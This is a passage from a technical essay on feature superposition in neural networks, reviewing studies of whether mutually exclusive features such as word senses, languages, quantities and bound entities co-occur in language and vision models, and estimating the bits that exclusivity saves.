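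Timkey and colleagues tested the effect with language models that predict words from explicit grammatical analyses, and varied how many analyses the models kept, from 1 to 1,000. With fewer analyses, misleading sentences caused more surprise at the word that settles the reading. (The increase was still far too small to explain how much such sentences slow human readers, which was the purpose of the study.)

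However, this argument doesn't show that the two "how" latents represent the readings accurately. If the question and degree directions overlap, interference could create some of the latents' activity or, as in the opposite pair, hide the weaker reading.

If the record is faithful, the relative strengths should match the probabilities of the readings, and changing the strengths should change the prediction. Clarke and colleagues tested neither. They also judged how unclear a use was from the whole phrase, including words after "how" that could not have affected the vector. For example, "How I train you" is unlikely to be a direct question once "I train" has appeared, but at "how" it might still have become one. A better test would compare the strengths of the latents with the probabilities that GPT-2 gives to next words such as "did" and "difficult".

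A wider SAE might hide the co-occurrence by giving ambiguous uses of "how" their own latent, as SAEs do with other common combinations. Clarke and colleagues doubt that separate latents could represent as many weightings of the meanings as a mixture can. They expect such clusters to persist in wider SAEs, or even grow as each meaning gets its own latent.

### Sentences with two grammatical readings

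Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, tested whether such latents affect the prediction. They used garden path sentences, which lead the reader towards one structure and then turn out to have another. After "After the politician signed the bill", a comma would make the bill the thing signed, while "was" would make it the subject of a new clause. The noun can't be both, so the object and subject readings are siblings. They also used sentences that begin like "The guitarist knew the song".

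The main experiments used Pythia-70m, a very small language model, and 24 sentences of each type. Hanna and Mueller looked for latents estimated to have a large effect on the difference in probability between the two continuations. They found 65 for the first type of sentence and 155 for the second, and labelled them by hand. In the upper layers, some detect objects and others detect subjects or the ends of clauses. On the ambiguous sentences, the latents for each reading had an average activation between 0.27 and 0.41, and on average more than half of each group was active.

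This result comes partly from how Hanna and Mueller chose the latents. Their score multiplies a latent's activation by its estimated influence, so a latent that never fired on these sentences could not have been selected. But some sentences must activate latents from both groups, because the average active share of each group was above 50%. If each sentence activated only one group, the two averages could not add up to more than 100%.

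A classifier trained on grammatically annotated text gave further evidence. It used the vectors at the verb and the noun to estimate how the two words were related. It gave both readings a moderate probability at every layer except the last, where it was unreliable.

To test the effect on predictions, Hanna and Mueller set the subject latents to 2.0 and the object latents to zero at the noun, and adjusted the end-of-clause latents to match. In the "signed the bill" sentences, this switched the model's preference from the object reading to the subject reading. Changing the same number of random latents had no effect. The model therefore uses these latents in its predictions, as the record hypothesis requires. But 2.0 is several times the natural average, so the test doesn't show how much the weaker activity on ordinary text affects predictions. The selected latents also don't reproduce the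 model's behaviour on their own. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, they scored 0.20 for one type of sentence and 3.48 for the other.

The latents behind a model's predictions partway through an ambiguous sentence seem to matter less once the sentence is complete. Hanna and Mueller asked Gemma 2 2B yes-or-no questions about finished garden path sentences, and it answered 83% correctly for one type and 71% for the other. The latents behind these answers had almost no overlap with those behind the earlier predictions, and changing the earlier latents had little effect on the answers. They did not test whether the model recognises that the two readings exclude each other, which they note is different from representing both.

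SAE latents may not be the best place to look for a record of both readings of an ambiguous sentence. *Priors in Time* (2025) argues that all valid readings must be stored in the same representation, so the similarities between a sentence's words should be about the same in garden path sentences as in unambiguous controls. With 50 garden path sentences written by GPT-5, the similarities between SAE codes changed sharply with the type of sentence, while the similarities within a component predictable from earlier context barely changed. This fits a stable record of both readings, but a component that ignored grammar would give the same result.

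### Two senses of "bank" or one word

When the same neuron or latent fires on both senses of "bank", it's tempting to conclude that it stores two concepts. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, warn that it may simply represent the word. They compared activations between pairs of sentences in a two-by-two design:

| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same word | "bank" as a lender, twice | "bank" as a lender and as a riverside |
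| Different word | a word and its synonym | two unrelated words |

One study took 407 nouns and verbs with at least two distant senses from text in which people had labelled the senses. It measured how similar the neuron activations were at the target word in nine models, from 110 million to 70 billion parameters. In every model, the same word with different meanings produced more similar activations than synonyms did. In the largest, LLaMA-2-70B, the average similarities were 0.117 and 0.076.

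To compare layers, Ait Hou and Hwa divide this gap by the full range of similarities:

$$R_{\text{lex}} = \frac{\text{same word, different meaning} \;-\; \text{different word, same meaning}}{\text{same word, same meaning} \;-\; \text{different word, different meaning}}$$

At 0, word and meaning would contribute equally, and at 1, the word would account for everything. The ratio mostly falls with depth:

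| Model | First layer | Last layer | Lowest value reported |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 | 0.74 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| BERT | 0.66 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| ELECTRA | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.25 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.91 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 0.91 | 0.26 | 0.25 |

The decline isn't steady, and in ELECTRA the effect of the word increases again in the later layers. The ratio stays above 0 throughout, so the word always contributes more than the meaning. This is less surprising for models that read from left to right, since the words that show which meaning is intended often come after the ambiguous word.

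The same pattern appears in SAEs. Of the latents active on an ambiguous word, 18–32% in GPT-2 and 19–36% in Pythia-410M were "sense-blind", meaning they fired for both senses with an average difference of less than half a standard deviation. An SAE with four times as many latents gave nearly the same shares for GPT-2, so a shortage of latents is unlikely to be the cause.

Ait Hou and Hwa describe these latents as blending senses, but they compare a latent's activity in sentences about lenders with its activity in other sentences about riversides, which doesn't test whether the two senses are active together. A latent for the word "bank" would count as sense-blind even if the two senses never overlapped. The 18–36% is therefore a measure of how often a careless choice of latents could produce a false violation, not of how often violations occur. Labelling the word's latent "riverside", for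 example, would make nearly every financial "bank" look like a violation, much as mislabelling the weekday hub would for "Friday".

A latent that responds similarly to both senses of a word doesn't necessarily represent that word. Ait Hou and Hwa take one GPT-2 latent as an example of a latent for word form. It responded similarly to both senses of 232 different words, but it fires on 47.5% of all inputs, far too many for any particular word. The sample was also small, with only about ten sentences per sense, so roughly a quarter of latents with no true difference between senses would exceed the half-standard-deviation limit by chance.

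Spelling may also explain another cluster that Clarke and colleagues found, in Gemma 2 2B. Its latents fire on possessive apostrophes and seem to distinguish named people, people in general and inanimate things, and intermediate cases activate two of them. But in the printed examples, every possessive under named people ends in an apostrophe and an "s", even in "Buyer's Premium" and "Owner's Manuals", while every possessive under people in general ends in a bare apostrophe, even "Jones'". These two latents could therefore differ by spelling, and the cases that activate both need not be ambiguous in meaning.

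### What shared activity costs

Ait Hou and Hwa also measured the practical cost of sense-blind neurons. In one test, a classifier had to identify the sense of 20 ambiguous words from GPT-2's activations:

| Neurons used | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| most sense-selective quarter | 89.8% |
| all | 88.3% |
| sense-blind | 83.6% |

The gap of about six points between the first and last rows overstates the loss of accuracy, because Ait Hou and Hwa chose the first group for its ability to separate senses. Comparing with all neurons is fairer, and suggests that the unselective ones reduce accuracy by 1.5 points. This is the accuracy of an outside classifier, so GPT-2 itself may or may not be affected.

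The second test used ROME, a method that edits a model's weights to change a fact it has learned. The edit was meant to change the prediction for one sense of a word without affecting the other. Restricting the edit to sense-selective neurons raised the selectivity score from 0.519 to 0.540, a small but statistically significant improvement (p = 0.002). Editing only the sense-blind neurons gave a score of 0.512.

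A third experiment is closer to the question of interference between siblings. Ait Hou and Hwa took the neurons selective for one sense of a word, replaced their activations with average values, and measured perplexity, which rises as predictions get worse. Changing the first sense's neurons raised perplexity by 0.55 on that sense's sentences and lowered it by 0.10 on the other's. Changing the second sense's neurons raised it by 2.62 on that sense's sentences and by 0.10 on the other's. At least in GPT-2, then, damaging the neurons for one sense has little effect on predictions for the other.

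Interference may also depend on how closely a word's senses are related. Cevoli, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *Shades of meaning*, review experiments in which people recognised words with unrelated meanings, such as "bark", more slowly than unambiguous words, but recognised words with several related senses faster. One explanation is that readers start from a blend of all the meanings, and that settling on one takes time if they are unrelated, while related senses support each other. This resembles the difference between harmful and constructive interference in small networks. Ait Hou and Hwa chose words with distant senses, so their tests don't cover the cases where shared activity is most likely to help.

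### Both senses in one picture

Image generators give more direct evidence that two senses can be active at once, because both can appear in the picture. In 2022, researchers noticed that DALL-E 2 sometimes drew both the animal and the sports equipment when prompted with the word "bat". *Schrödinger's Bat* (White and Cotterell, 2022) investigated this in Stable Diffusion, a similar but smaller model that encodes the prompt as vectors and uses them to guide the removal of noise from a random image.

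White and Cotterell first averaged the encodings of two prompts, such as "cat" and "tree". Both objects appeared in 41.5% of the images, only one in about 55%, and neither in 3.3%. These figures cover only pairs for which they had already seen the method work, so both objects would probably appear less often with random pairs.

Siblings behaved differently. Averaging "cat" with "dog" produced a hybrid animal, and averaging a completely black cat with a completely white one produced a single black and white cat. White and Cotterell suggest that similar concepts share space in the encoding. If so, averaging nearly perpendicular directions would preserve both concepts, while averaging siblings would give something in between, like the midpoints on the circle of weekdays. But the training images could also explain the difference, because a picture of a cat often has a tree in it, whereas the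 prompt "cat" usually goes with a picture of one animal.

White and Cotterell estimated directions for the two senses of words such as "bat" from a few handwritten prompts. When they removed both components from the encoding and added one back, that sense appeared more often in the images. A feature for the word alone would not explain this, or why an unedited prompt can produce both objects, so an ambiguous word seems to activate two sibling features in this encoder.

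A text model could have the same mixture without anyone noticing. An image generator can draw both senses of "bat", but a text model translating the word into French has to output a word for either the animal or the equipment, and later words follow that choice. The lack of visible double meanings in generated text is therefore poor evidence that the second sense was inactive.

### Quantities between "some" and "all"

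Mixed categories, unlike ambiguous words, aren't resolved by more context. "Most of the state", for example, falls between "some of" and "all of". In a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, Clarke and colleagues found a cluster of latents that fire on the word "of" after a quantity. One fires in every case, and separate ones fire for "one of" a stated number, "some of" and "all of". For "most of", the "some" and "all" latents fire together.

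When the latents for "some" and "all" are active together, the text tends to have a smaller quantity, such as "many of", if "some" is stronger, and a larger one, such as "almost all of", if "all" is stronger. The latent for "one of" a stated number combines with "all" in a similar way, on phrases such as "each of the four datasets". These combinations are systematic enough to predict from what each latent does alone.

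When the latents for "some" and "all" both fire on "most of", they together represent a third quantity, but a count of violations would still include each case. "Some" and "all" are also less exclusive than they look, since "all of them left" implies that some of them did. If quantities lie along a curve in activation space, neighbouring latents would both fire for values between them. This makes a high violation rate hard to interpret for any sibling latents on a scale, such as sizes, ages or degrees of certainty.

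The drawback is that a real co-occurrence could look like an intermediate value. "Some or all of the data" mentions both quantities without meaning "most". If Gemma added the two directions, a later layer might be unable to distinguish this phrase from "most of the data". That would be a hidden error like the false reading in the pentagon. Clarke and colleagues don't report what happens with such phrases.

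The choice of SAE also affects how mixed the category looks. The cluster comes from an SAE with about 80 active latents per token. A similar cluster had much more distinct categories in an SAE of the same width with only 22 active latents per token, so the measured violation rate would depend heavily on the SAE.

### Two languages in one text

Text that switches between languages is a clearer case, because each word usually has a known language. In *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025) compared translations of the same sentences to find latents that were much more active in one language than in nine others. They then replaced the final noun in short sentences with its equivalent in another language, and measured the language latents on that word in Gemma 2 2B.

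When French and Korean nouns followed Spanish text, they activated the Spanish latent more than they did alone, though less than Spanish nouns did in the same position. The latent for the noun's own language became less active. Both effects were larger for French than for Korean, and larger in deeper layers. So the language of the context partly replaces the language of the word, and on average a French noun in a Spanish sentence activates both latents.

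A negative overlap between the Spanish and French directions would lower the French readout, but context could also lower it without interference, by changing how strongly the model represents each language. Deng and colleagues used only five sentences per language. They also compared nouns in context with nouns alone, so some of the change may come from having any words before the noun.

Labels can mislead here too. In six layers, the second-strongest latent for French was also among the two strongest for Spanish, so it may represent something the two languages share.

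A weakly active second language can affect what a model writes. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) examined cases in which Qwen models switched to Chinese unexpectedly. The Chinese latent's pre-activation, which the SAE uses to decide whether the latent fires, rose over the tokens before the switch. Subtracting the latent's direction from the vector just before the switch made switching less common, and subtracting more reduced it further. Subtracting an irrelevant language's direction had almost no effect. A count based on a high firing threshold could miss this early rise.

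Park, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs*, measured the effect on answers. They gave ten models factual questions in English, in one of nine other languages, and in two mixtures, where either English or the other language supplied the grammar. The score, F1, measures the overlap between the words of the model's answer and those of the correct one:

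| Question | Share of English tokens | Average F1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| English | all | 14.8 |
| Mixed, English grammar | 59% | 11.3 |
| Mixed, other grammar | 40% | 8.7 |
| Other language | none | 6.7 |

Mixtures with English grammar score 3.5 points lower than English, and those with the other language's grammar score 6.2 points lower (before rounding). Some loss is expected, because the models are much worse in the other languages and a mixture contains less English. If the score depended only on the share of English tokens, the mixtures would get about 11.5 and 9.9. By this rough standard, mixing itself barely lowers the score when the grammar is English and lowers it by about 1.2 points when it isn't. The clearest evidence that mixing does lower scores comes from three Qwen models, which scored lower on questions with the other language's grammar than on questions in either language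 alone.

Park and colleagues also compared the activation vectors of mixed questions with those of the single-language versions. The vectors of the mixed questions were closer to one language than to the other. English grammar moved them towards English, and the other language's grammar moved them away from it. The closer a mixed question was to English, the smaller its loss tended to be (a correlation of 0.485). However, they averaged the vectors over all the words of a question, so closeness to English could mean either that every word's vector mixes the two languages unequally, or that each word's vector represents only one language and the English words dominate the average. Only the first would violate exclusivity on a single token.

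### A comparison with speech models

*Phonological Interference in Multilingual Speech Models* (Yanuka, Giryes and Alper, 2026) goes further in tracing the cause of such errors. It tests two models that transcribe speech as phonemes, the basic sounds of a language, and one that generates speech from them. When a recording or sentence switched language, the models often replaced sounds that only one of the languages has. For example, an English "r" next to French became a French one. The models' recall for such sounds fell by 32–79% when both languages were present, and by much less for sounds that the two languages share.

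Yanuka and colleagues call this interference and trace it to the models' estimate of the language, rather than to overlapping directions. The models form this estimate from the whole utterance, so switching languages partway through produces a blend. The estimate lies in a 15-dimensional subspace. To test its role, they took recordings in one language and moved the estimate towards another. The two transcription models then lost 86–88% of their recall for sounds found only in the original language, while a similar change in a random subspace had little effect.

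A shortage of dimensions probably doesn't cause the blend. The average vectors of the study's 16 languages, measured from their common centre, span 15 dimensions, the most they can. Replacing the language estimate with one from a short stretch of speech or text around each position also removed 34–69% of the interference without adding dimensions. The models can therefore represent the right language in the same subspace, but they use too much context to estimate it. Language latents in text models could blend for the same reason.

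When Yanuka and colleagues supplied the true language at every point, 65–79% of the interference disappeared. Overlapping directions could cause some of the rest, but the study doesn't report the angles between the languages' directions or separate overlap from other causes.

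## Several entities in one context

An ambiguous word can activate two supposedly exclusive features on one token, but in a passage about two cities or two people, the features are usually active on different tokens. Language models are transformers, which hold a separate vector for every token, so the Paris feature can be active at one position and the Rome feature at another. No matter how much their directions overlap, the two features can't interfere until something brings both into the same vector.

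### One sentence, position by position

When a model processes the sentence "Ann lives in Paris and Bo lives in Rome", with one token per word, it has a vector at each position. Information moves between these vectors only through attention, which adds to the vector at each position a weighted average of information from that position and earlier ones.

| Token | What its vector can contain | Cities |
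| --- | --- | --- |
| Ann | Ann | none |
| lives in | Ann | none |
| Paris | Paris, with Ann | Paris |
| and Bo lives in | Bo, with anything copied from the first half | none or Paris |
| Rome | Rome, with Bo and anything copied from the first half | Rome or both |
| full stop | a summary of the sentence | possibly both |

Ann's vector can't contain Paris, because Paris comes later in the text. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) point out in *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* that a later token can still use the vector as an address to find the city.

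The two cities can meet in three places:

- Tokens that gather information from the whole passage, such as the full stop, may record both.
- The single vector of an embedding model, which may be an average of the token vectors, has to hold both cities, just as the small networks that stored whole passages had to hold several months.
- When the model answers a question about Bo's city, attention may retrieve a mixture of Rome and Paris.

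The mixture is easy to calculate. Suppose attention puts a weight of $a$ on Rome's position and $1-a$ on Paris's, and passes on the two directions unchanged. If the directions have length 1 and an overlap of $c$, the readouts are

$$\text{Rome: } a + (1-a)c \qquad\qquad \text{Paris: } (1-a) + ac$$

Rome's lead over Paris is $(2a-1)(1-c)$. Rome therefore leads whenever it gets more than half of the attention, and overlap only narrows the lead. With $a = 0.8$, the lead is 0.6 for perpendicular directions and 0.3 for an overlap of 0.5. Other interference could overturn the smaller lead more easily.

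A mixture can also produce the highest readout for a city that the text never mentions. If Paris and Rome were non-neighbours in the pentagon, the unmentioned city between them would have the highest readout whenever Rome received between 38% and 62% of the attention.

### Interference and binding failure

The absent city results from interference. In a binding failure, by contrast, the network reads both Paris and Rome correctly but attaches them to the wrong people.

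Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks*, explain binding failures through the "superposition catastrophe", a term from the neuroscience of the 1980s. A red apple and a green pear activate the features red, green, apple and pear. So do a green apple and a red pear, and a network that records only the active features can't distinguish the two scenes. In the example with the cities, the sum

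$$h = w_{\text{Ann}} + w_{\text{Paris}} + w_{\text{Bo}} + w_{\text{Rome}}$$

is the same if Ann lives in Rome and Bo lives in Paris. All four directions can be at right angles, and every readout can be perfect, but the vector still doesn't show who lives where. Despite its name, the catastrophe doesn't require superposition. It comes from adding up the features of several objects, so extra dimensions for the same features wouldn't prevent it.

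The simplest remedy that Greff and colleagues describe is a separate slot for each object. They count models with self-attention, including transformers, as having such slots. Another remedy multiplies each object's features by a vector for its role, such as "first person", and adds up the resulting matrices. The network can then recover each object exactly if the role vectors are linearly independent, but this takes a lot of space. Eight numbers for the role and 50 for the city produce a matrix with 400 entries.

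Greff and colleagues also discuss slots that each belong to one category of object and so can't represent two objects of the same category at once. A subspace for an exclusive group, such as cities, has a similar limitation because it can represent one city compactly but has no proper place for a second.

### Tags that link entities to attributes

Keeping Paris and Rome at separate positions isn't enough to answer a question about Bo, because the model also has to find the right position. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found that models mark each pair with a tag, which they call a binding ID. Their main task placed Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, then asked for the city of one of them. They proposed that the vector at the $k$th country is the sum of two parts,

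$$f(\text{country}) + b(k)$$

where $b(k)$ is the tag for pair $k$, and that the vector at the person's name contains a matching tag. To answer a question about Bob, the model looks for the country whose tag matches his.

Feng and Steinhardt tested this on LLaMA-30b. They estimated the difference between the first and second tags from 500 samples, then used it to swap the tags. When they swapped only the countries' tags, the model gave the originally correct answer at most 3% of the time, down from at least 99%. Swapping only the people's tags had the same effect. Swapping both restored accuracy to at least 97%, as the theory predicts. Random vectors of the same size had almost no effect.

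The tags can interfere with one another. In LLaMA-13b, Feng and Steinhardt removed the original tags and added new ones at varying distances apart. Accuracy was high when the new tags were far apart but fell to about 50%, which is chance for two pairs, when they were close together. In this case, binding fails because the tags are too similar, not because France and Thailand are.

Each country has only one of the tags "first" and "second", so a model might pack these tags into a small subspace, as it might with weekdays. The tags sit on different tokens, but the model has to tell them apart when it retrieves an answer. Two exclusive features can therefore cause errors even if they are never active in the same vector.

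### Retrieval with more entities

With two or three pairs, position in the list explains retrieval well. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested up to 20 pairs or triples in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They designed pairs of contexts so that three possible ways of finding the answer would give different results:

| Position | Original context | Second context |
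| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Ann, ale | Joe, ale |
| 2 | Joe, jam | Ann, pie |
| 3 | Pete, pie | Pete, jam |
| 4 | Tim, tea | Tim, tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |

They copied the vector at the last token of the second context into the original context, just before the model retrieves its answer. If the vector records the position of the queried pair, the model should answer "jam", the second item in the original list. If it records the name Ann, the answer should be "ale". If it contains a pointer to the word "pie", the answer should be "pie".

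Position, the name and the pointer all influenced the answers. In Gemma 2 2B with 20 groups, position almost completely determined the answer for the first and last groups but explained only about 20% of the answers for the middle ones, where the model relied more on the name and the pointer. The answers that none of the three predicted were mostly items close to the indicated position. Predictions that combined all three had a similarity of 0.95 to the real distribution of answers, compared with 0.44 for position alone and 0.50 for assuming that every item is equally likely.

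The positional signal blurred because of the number of groups rather than the length of the text. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues padded shorter lists with neutral sentences to the length of the 20-group list, the results stayed close to those without padding. Classifiers also identified the positions of middle groups less accurately as the list grew, so the vectors for neighbouring positions probably become more alike. The experiment deliberately made the three sources point to different items. In ordinary text they all point to the same item, so these results don't mean that the model usually answers wrongly.

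Other experiments also suggest that models confuse neighbouring entities and carry separate signals for position and identity. When *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) removed a tag from an object's token in CodeLlama-13B, about 80% of the resulting errors named an object next to the correct one in the list. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) found that the vectors attention compares have separate subspaces for the order of entities and for their identity.

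Ravulapalli and Chadha gave models lists that paired entities with tasks, sometimes followed by unrelated filler, and then asked for one entity's task. They measured how often the models answered correctly as the number of pairs rose. Among 12 models with up to 3 billion parameters, the number of pairs at which recall had fallen halfway to chance grew roughly with the 0.82 power of the parameter count, so doubling the parameter count would raise this number by about 77%.

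With eight pairs and no filler, eight models answered between 27% and 96% of questions correctly, with a median of 54%. After 256 tokens of filler, the range was 10% to 31%. Even with a single pair, filler lowered recall by a median of 14 percentage points across the 12 models. A single pair has no siblings, so a decline in recall is poor evidence that siblings interfere with each other.

Ravulapalli and Chadha also tested the effect of overlap directly. Across 29 models, those with less overlap between the vectors for different entities tended to handle more pairs (a correlation of −0.52), but this comparison is weak because the models come from only ten families and differ in many other ways. The researchers therefore looked at individual errors within seven models. Position in the list predicted errors with a score between 0.59 and 0.84, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Adding the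 overlap between entity vectors changed this score by at most 0.005. When a model gave a wrong answer, it was no more likely than chance to choose the task of the entity with the greatest overlap.

This is the best available evidence that overlap matters little for these errors, but it covers only overlap between entities, such as Ann and Bo. Overlap between values, such as Paris and Rome, could still matter. Ravulapalli and Chadha also show that recall is the same whether the model has lost a value or has stored it but can't find it. A model that stores every value but finds only 60% of them has the same recall as one that loses 40% and finds the rest.

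### Two entities on one token

In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) looked for supposedly exclusive features at tokens where they might occur together. They gave Qwen3-32B 10,000 prompts that each described eight characters, with four sentences per character. Each character's description implied one of 15 traits, such as "patient" or "brave", and the researchers used classifiers to try to recover every character's trait from the vectors at the full stops.

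The classifiers identified the current character's trait almost perfectly and the previous character's trait with high accuracy. They did worse for characters further back, except the first character. The model therefore holds two sibling traits in one vector, but it represents them differently. The classifiers for "the current character is brave" and "the previous character is brave" used nearly unrelated weights, with a correlation of 0.11.

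Bogdan and Lindsey call these two forms slots. Unlike the slots of Greff and colleagues, they share a single vector. Each slot holds only one trait at a time, so traits can remain exclusive within a slot even when the token carries two. An SAE latent for bravery in the current slot might not fire for the previous character, and counting co-occurrences would then show no violation of exclusivity. A second slot could also hold the day missing from Gupta and colleagues' weekday plane, although nobody has tested weekdays this way.

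The second slot has limited uses. Bogdan and Lindsey copied vectors from one prompt into another to see which information affects the answers. Changing the previous-character slot affected the answer to "Who came after Alice?", but it had virtually no effect on the model's answer about whether anyone in the list was tall. For that question, the model used the tokens that described the tall character. A classifier can therefore find both siblings in a vector even when the model uses only one of them for a given task.

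Some sentences require a model to represent two relations on one token. In "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks", the token "food" has to represent both that Alice prepares it and that Bob consumes it. Qwen3-32B was barely above chance at completing sentences about who prepares or consumes what, and several much larger models often failed too. Most models were nearly perfect when each relation had its own sentence. They also did much better when the object came first, as in "Food is prepared by Alice and consumed by Bob", because each name can then carry its own relation. Two newer models, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, mostly succeeded on the difficult version, so this isn't a fixed limit of transformers.

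These errors look like binding failures because the models chose the wrong one of two objects in the text. But Bogdan and Lindsey excluded answers that named neither object, which made up as much as 21% of a model's answers. Interference between "food" and "drinks" could have caused some of the excluded answers.

### Objects in images

Vision-language models, which take both images and text, have the same problem when a picture contains several objects. *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models* (Campbell, Rane and colleagues, 2024) tested four models, including GPT-4o, on finding a target among other objects. When the target had a unique colour, accuracy was perfect even with 50 other objects. When the target was a green L among red Ls and green Ts, accuracy was about 90% with five objects and fell substantially as more were added.

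Campbell and colleagues also asked the models to describe scenes and counted the "feature triplets" in each scene, such as a green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle, where one pair shares a colour and another shares a shape. A model might report a yellow X in such a scene. The models made more errors in their descriptions when a scene contained more triplets, and the number of objects alone didn't explain this.

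The superposition catastrophe doesn't fully explain this result either. With a simple list of features, a green X and a yellow triangle would allow a yellow X without a third object. The extra errors from triplets suggest that objects with a feature in common compete for attention.

Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, looked for this competition inside Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They showed the model single letters in four shapes and four colours and compared the resulting vectors. If the model builds each object from separate colour and shape features, a green L should be somewhat similar to both a green T and a red L. If every combination has its own representation, these similarities should disappear. The measured similarities correlated at 0.93 with the first pattern and 0.63 with the second. In scenes with 50 objects, the model also attended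 more to objects that shared a feature with the target than to those that shared none.

Haputhanthri and colleagues attribute binding errors to interference between these partly overlapping representations. But a green L and a green T overlap because both are green, which would happen even if every colour and shape had its own dimension. A small calculation shows that this is enough to cause trouble. Let all the colour and shape directions be perpendicular and have length 1, and let the model search for a green T with the sum of those two directions. The match is 2 for a green T, 1 for a green L or a red T, and 0 for a blue H. Attention weights grow exponentially with the match, so assume that each is proportional to $e^{3 \times \text{match}}$:

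| Other objects | Share of attention on the target |
| --- | --- |
| 4 that share one feature with it | 83% |
| 49 that share one feature with it | 29% |
| 49 that share no features with it | 89% |

The target loses most of the attention to the 49 partial matches, even though no two sibling directions overlap. The numbers are invented, but the pattern resembles the results of both studies.

As a remedy, Haputhanthri and colleagues trained one version of the model to write down the coordinates, colour and shape of each object in turn before answering, and another to answer directly. Both were nearly perfect at finding a single target, but only the version that wrote down objects first could handle scenes with several targets. It also attended less to the other objects. In a counting task with training examples of up to ten objects, the direct version's accuracy fell to zero on larger counts.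 Binding may not be the cause, since a model trained to answer with numbers up to ten may fail to produce larger ones.

Pooled embeddings allow fewer such remedies because only one vector remains. Vaithinathan Aravindan, Jha and Kulkarni (2025), in *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?*, studied CLIP, an image encoder that summarises a picture in 768 numbers. For one picture of a red square and a green circle, the prompt "a green square" led CLIP to focus on both objects. They also scored how much each pair of features shared neurons in the encoder, and found that pairs with more sharing had more similar embeddings. They describe the correlation as weak and say that the causal link needs further study.

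A more basic problem is that their score adds up how strongly each neuron favours either feature, so one neuron for red and another for squares get the same total as two neurons that each respond equally to both. The score therefore can't show whether the two features share neurons.

### Isolating overlap between siblings

None of these studies separates errors caused by overlap between sibling directions, such as those for Paris and Rome, from errors with other causes. Feng and Steinhardt directly controlled the distance between representations, but only for the tags, while Ravulapalli and Chadha separated overlap from position only for the entities. The image experiments mostly involve objects that share a feature.

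A better test would keep the sentence and positions fixed and use pairs of cities whose directions overlap by different amounts. But cities with similar directions may also have similar meanings, and a model could confuse them for other reasons. Researchers could reduce this problem by editing the activations to change the overlap without changing the text.

The test should also record answers that don't appear in the text. Feng and Steinhardt's accuracy measure would miss these answers because it compares only the countries in the context. If the model confuses the tags, it should name the other city in the sentence. If it misreads a mixture of Paris and Rome, it should sometimes name a third city, most often when attention is split almost evenly between the two cities.

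## How much capacity exclusivity saves

Packing siblings together is worthwhile only if the space it frees makes up for the errors it causes. We can measure that space in bits, which depend only on how the features occur, or in dimensions, which also depend on the directions and the readout.

### The saving in bits

The entropy of a yes-or-no feature is the average number of bits needed to record its value. For a feature present with probability $p$, it is

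$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

Recording $n$ features separately takes the sum of their entropies. Recording them together takes their joint entropy, which is lower if they depend on one another. The difference is the total correlation:

$$TC = \sum_{i=1}^{n} H(f_i) - H(f_1, \dots, f_n)$$

Huang and Hahn use this quantity to measure the dependence between subspaces. Within a group of siblings, it is the number of bits per input that a code can save by using their dependence.

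If exactly one of ten equally likely sibling features is active on every input, each is present with probability 0.1 and has an entropy of 0.332 + 0.137 = 0.469 bits. The ten entropies add up to 4.69 bits. The joint entropy is $\log_2 10 = 3.32$ bits, because the group has ten equally likely states. Exclusivity therefore saves 4.69 − 3.32 = 1.37 bits.

Now let two siblings, chosen at random, be active on 5% of inputs:

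- The average number of active siblings rises to 1.05, so each is present with probability 0.105 and has an entropy of 0.485 bits. The ten together have 4.85 bits.
- Recording whether one or two siblings are active takes $H(0.05) = 0.286$ bits.
- Recording which one is active takes $0.95 \times \log_2 10 = 3.156$ bits on average.
- Recording which of the 45 possible pairs is active takes $0.05 \times \log_2 45 = 0.275$ bits on average.

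The joint entropy is therefore 3.72 bits, and the saving falls by about a sixth, to 4.85 − 3.72 = 1.13 bits. The first violations reduce the saving the most. If two siblings are active at once on just 1% of inputs, the loss is about 5%.

Larger groups save only slightly more bits. With exactly one of $n$ siblings active, the saving is $(n-1)\log_2\frac{n}{n-1}$ bits, which approaches 1.44 as $n$ grows. A group of 1,000 saves 1.44 of the 11.4 bits needed to encode its members separately, or 13%, compared with 29% for the group of ten.

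These examples are generous because some sibling is always active. Most groups are silent on most tokens, and the saving then almost disappears. For ten siblings of which at most one is active:

| Share of inputs with an active sibling | Separate bits | Joint bits | Bits saved | Share saved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 4.69 | 3.32 | 1.37 | 29% |
| 50% | 2.86 | 2.66 | 0.20 | 7% |
| 10% | 0.808 | 0.801 | 0.007 | 0.8% |
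| 1% | 0.1141 | 0.1140 | 0.00007 | 0.06% |

Co-occurrence also removes more of the saving when a group is rare. Suppose a group is active on 10% of inputs, and two of its features are active together on 5% of those. The same 5% rate removed a sixth of the first group's saving, but here it removes 97%, because ten independent features of this frequency would occur together about as often.

A serious drawback of using total correlation to measure exclusivity is that it also rises when features occur together more often than they would by chance. The earlier pair of sibling features, which each appear on one token in 1,000 and have a lift of 10, has about 14 times the total correlation of a perfectly exclusive pair of the same frequency. A large value counts as a saving from exclusivity only if the lifts are below 1.

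### Why bits are not dimensions

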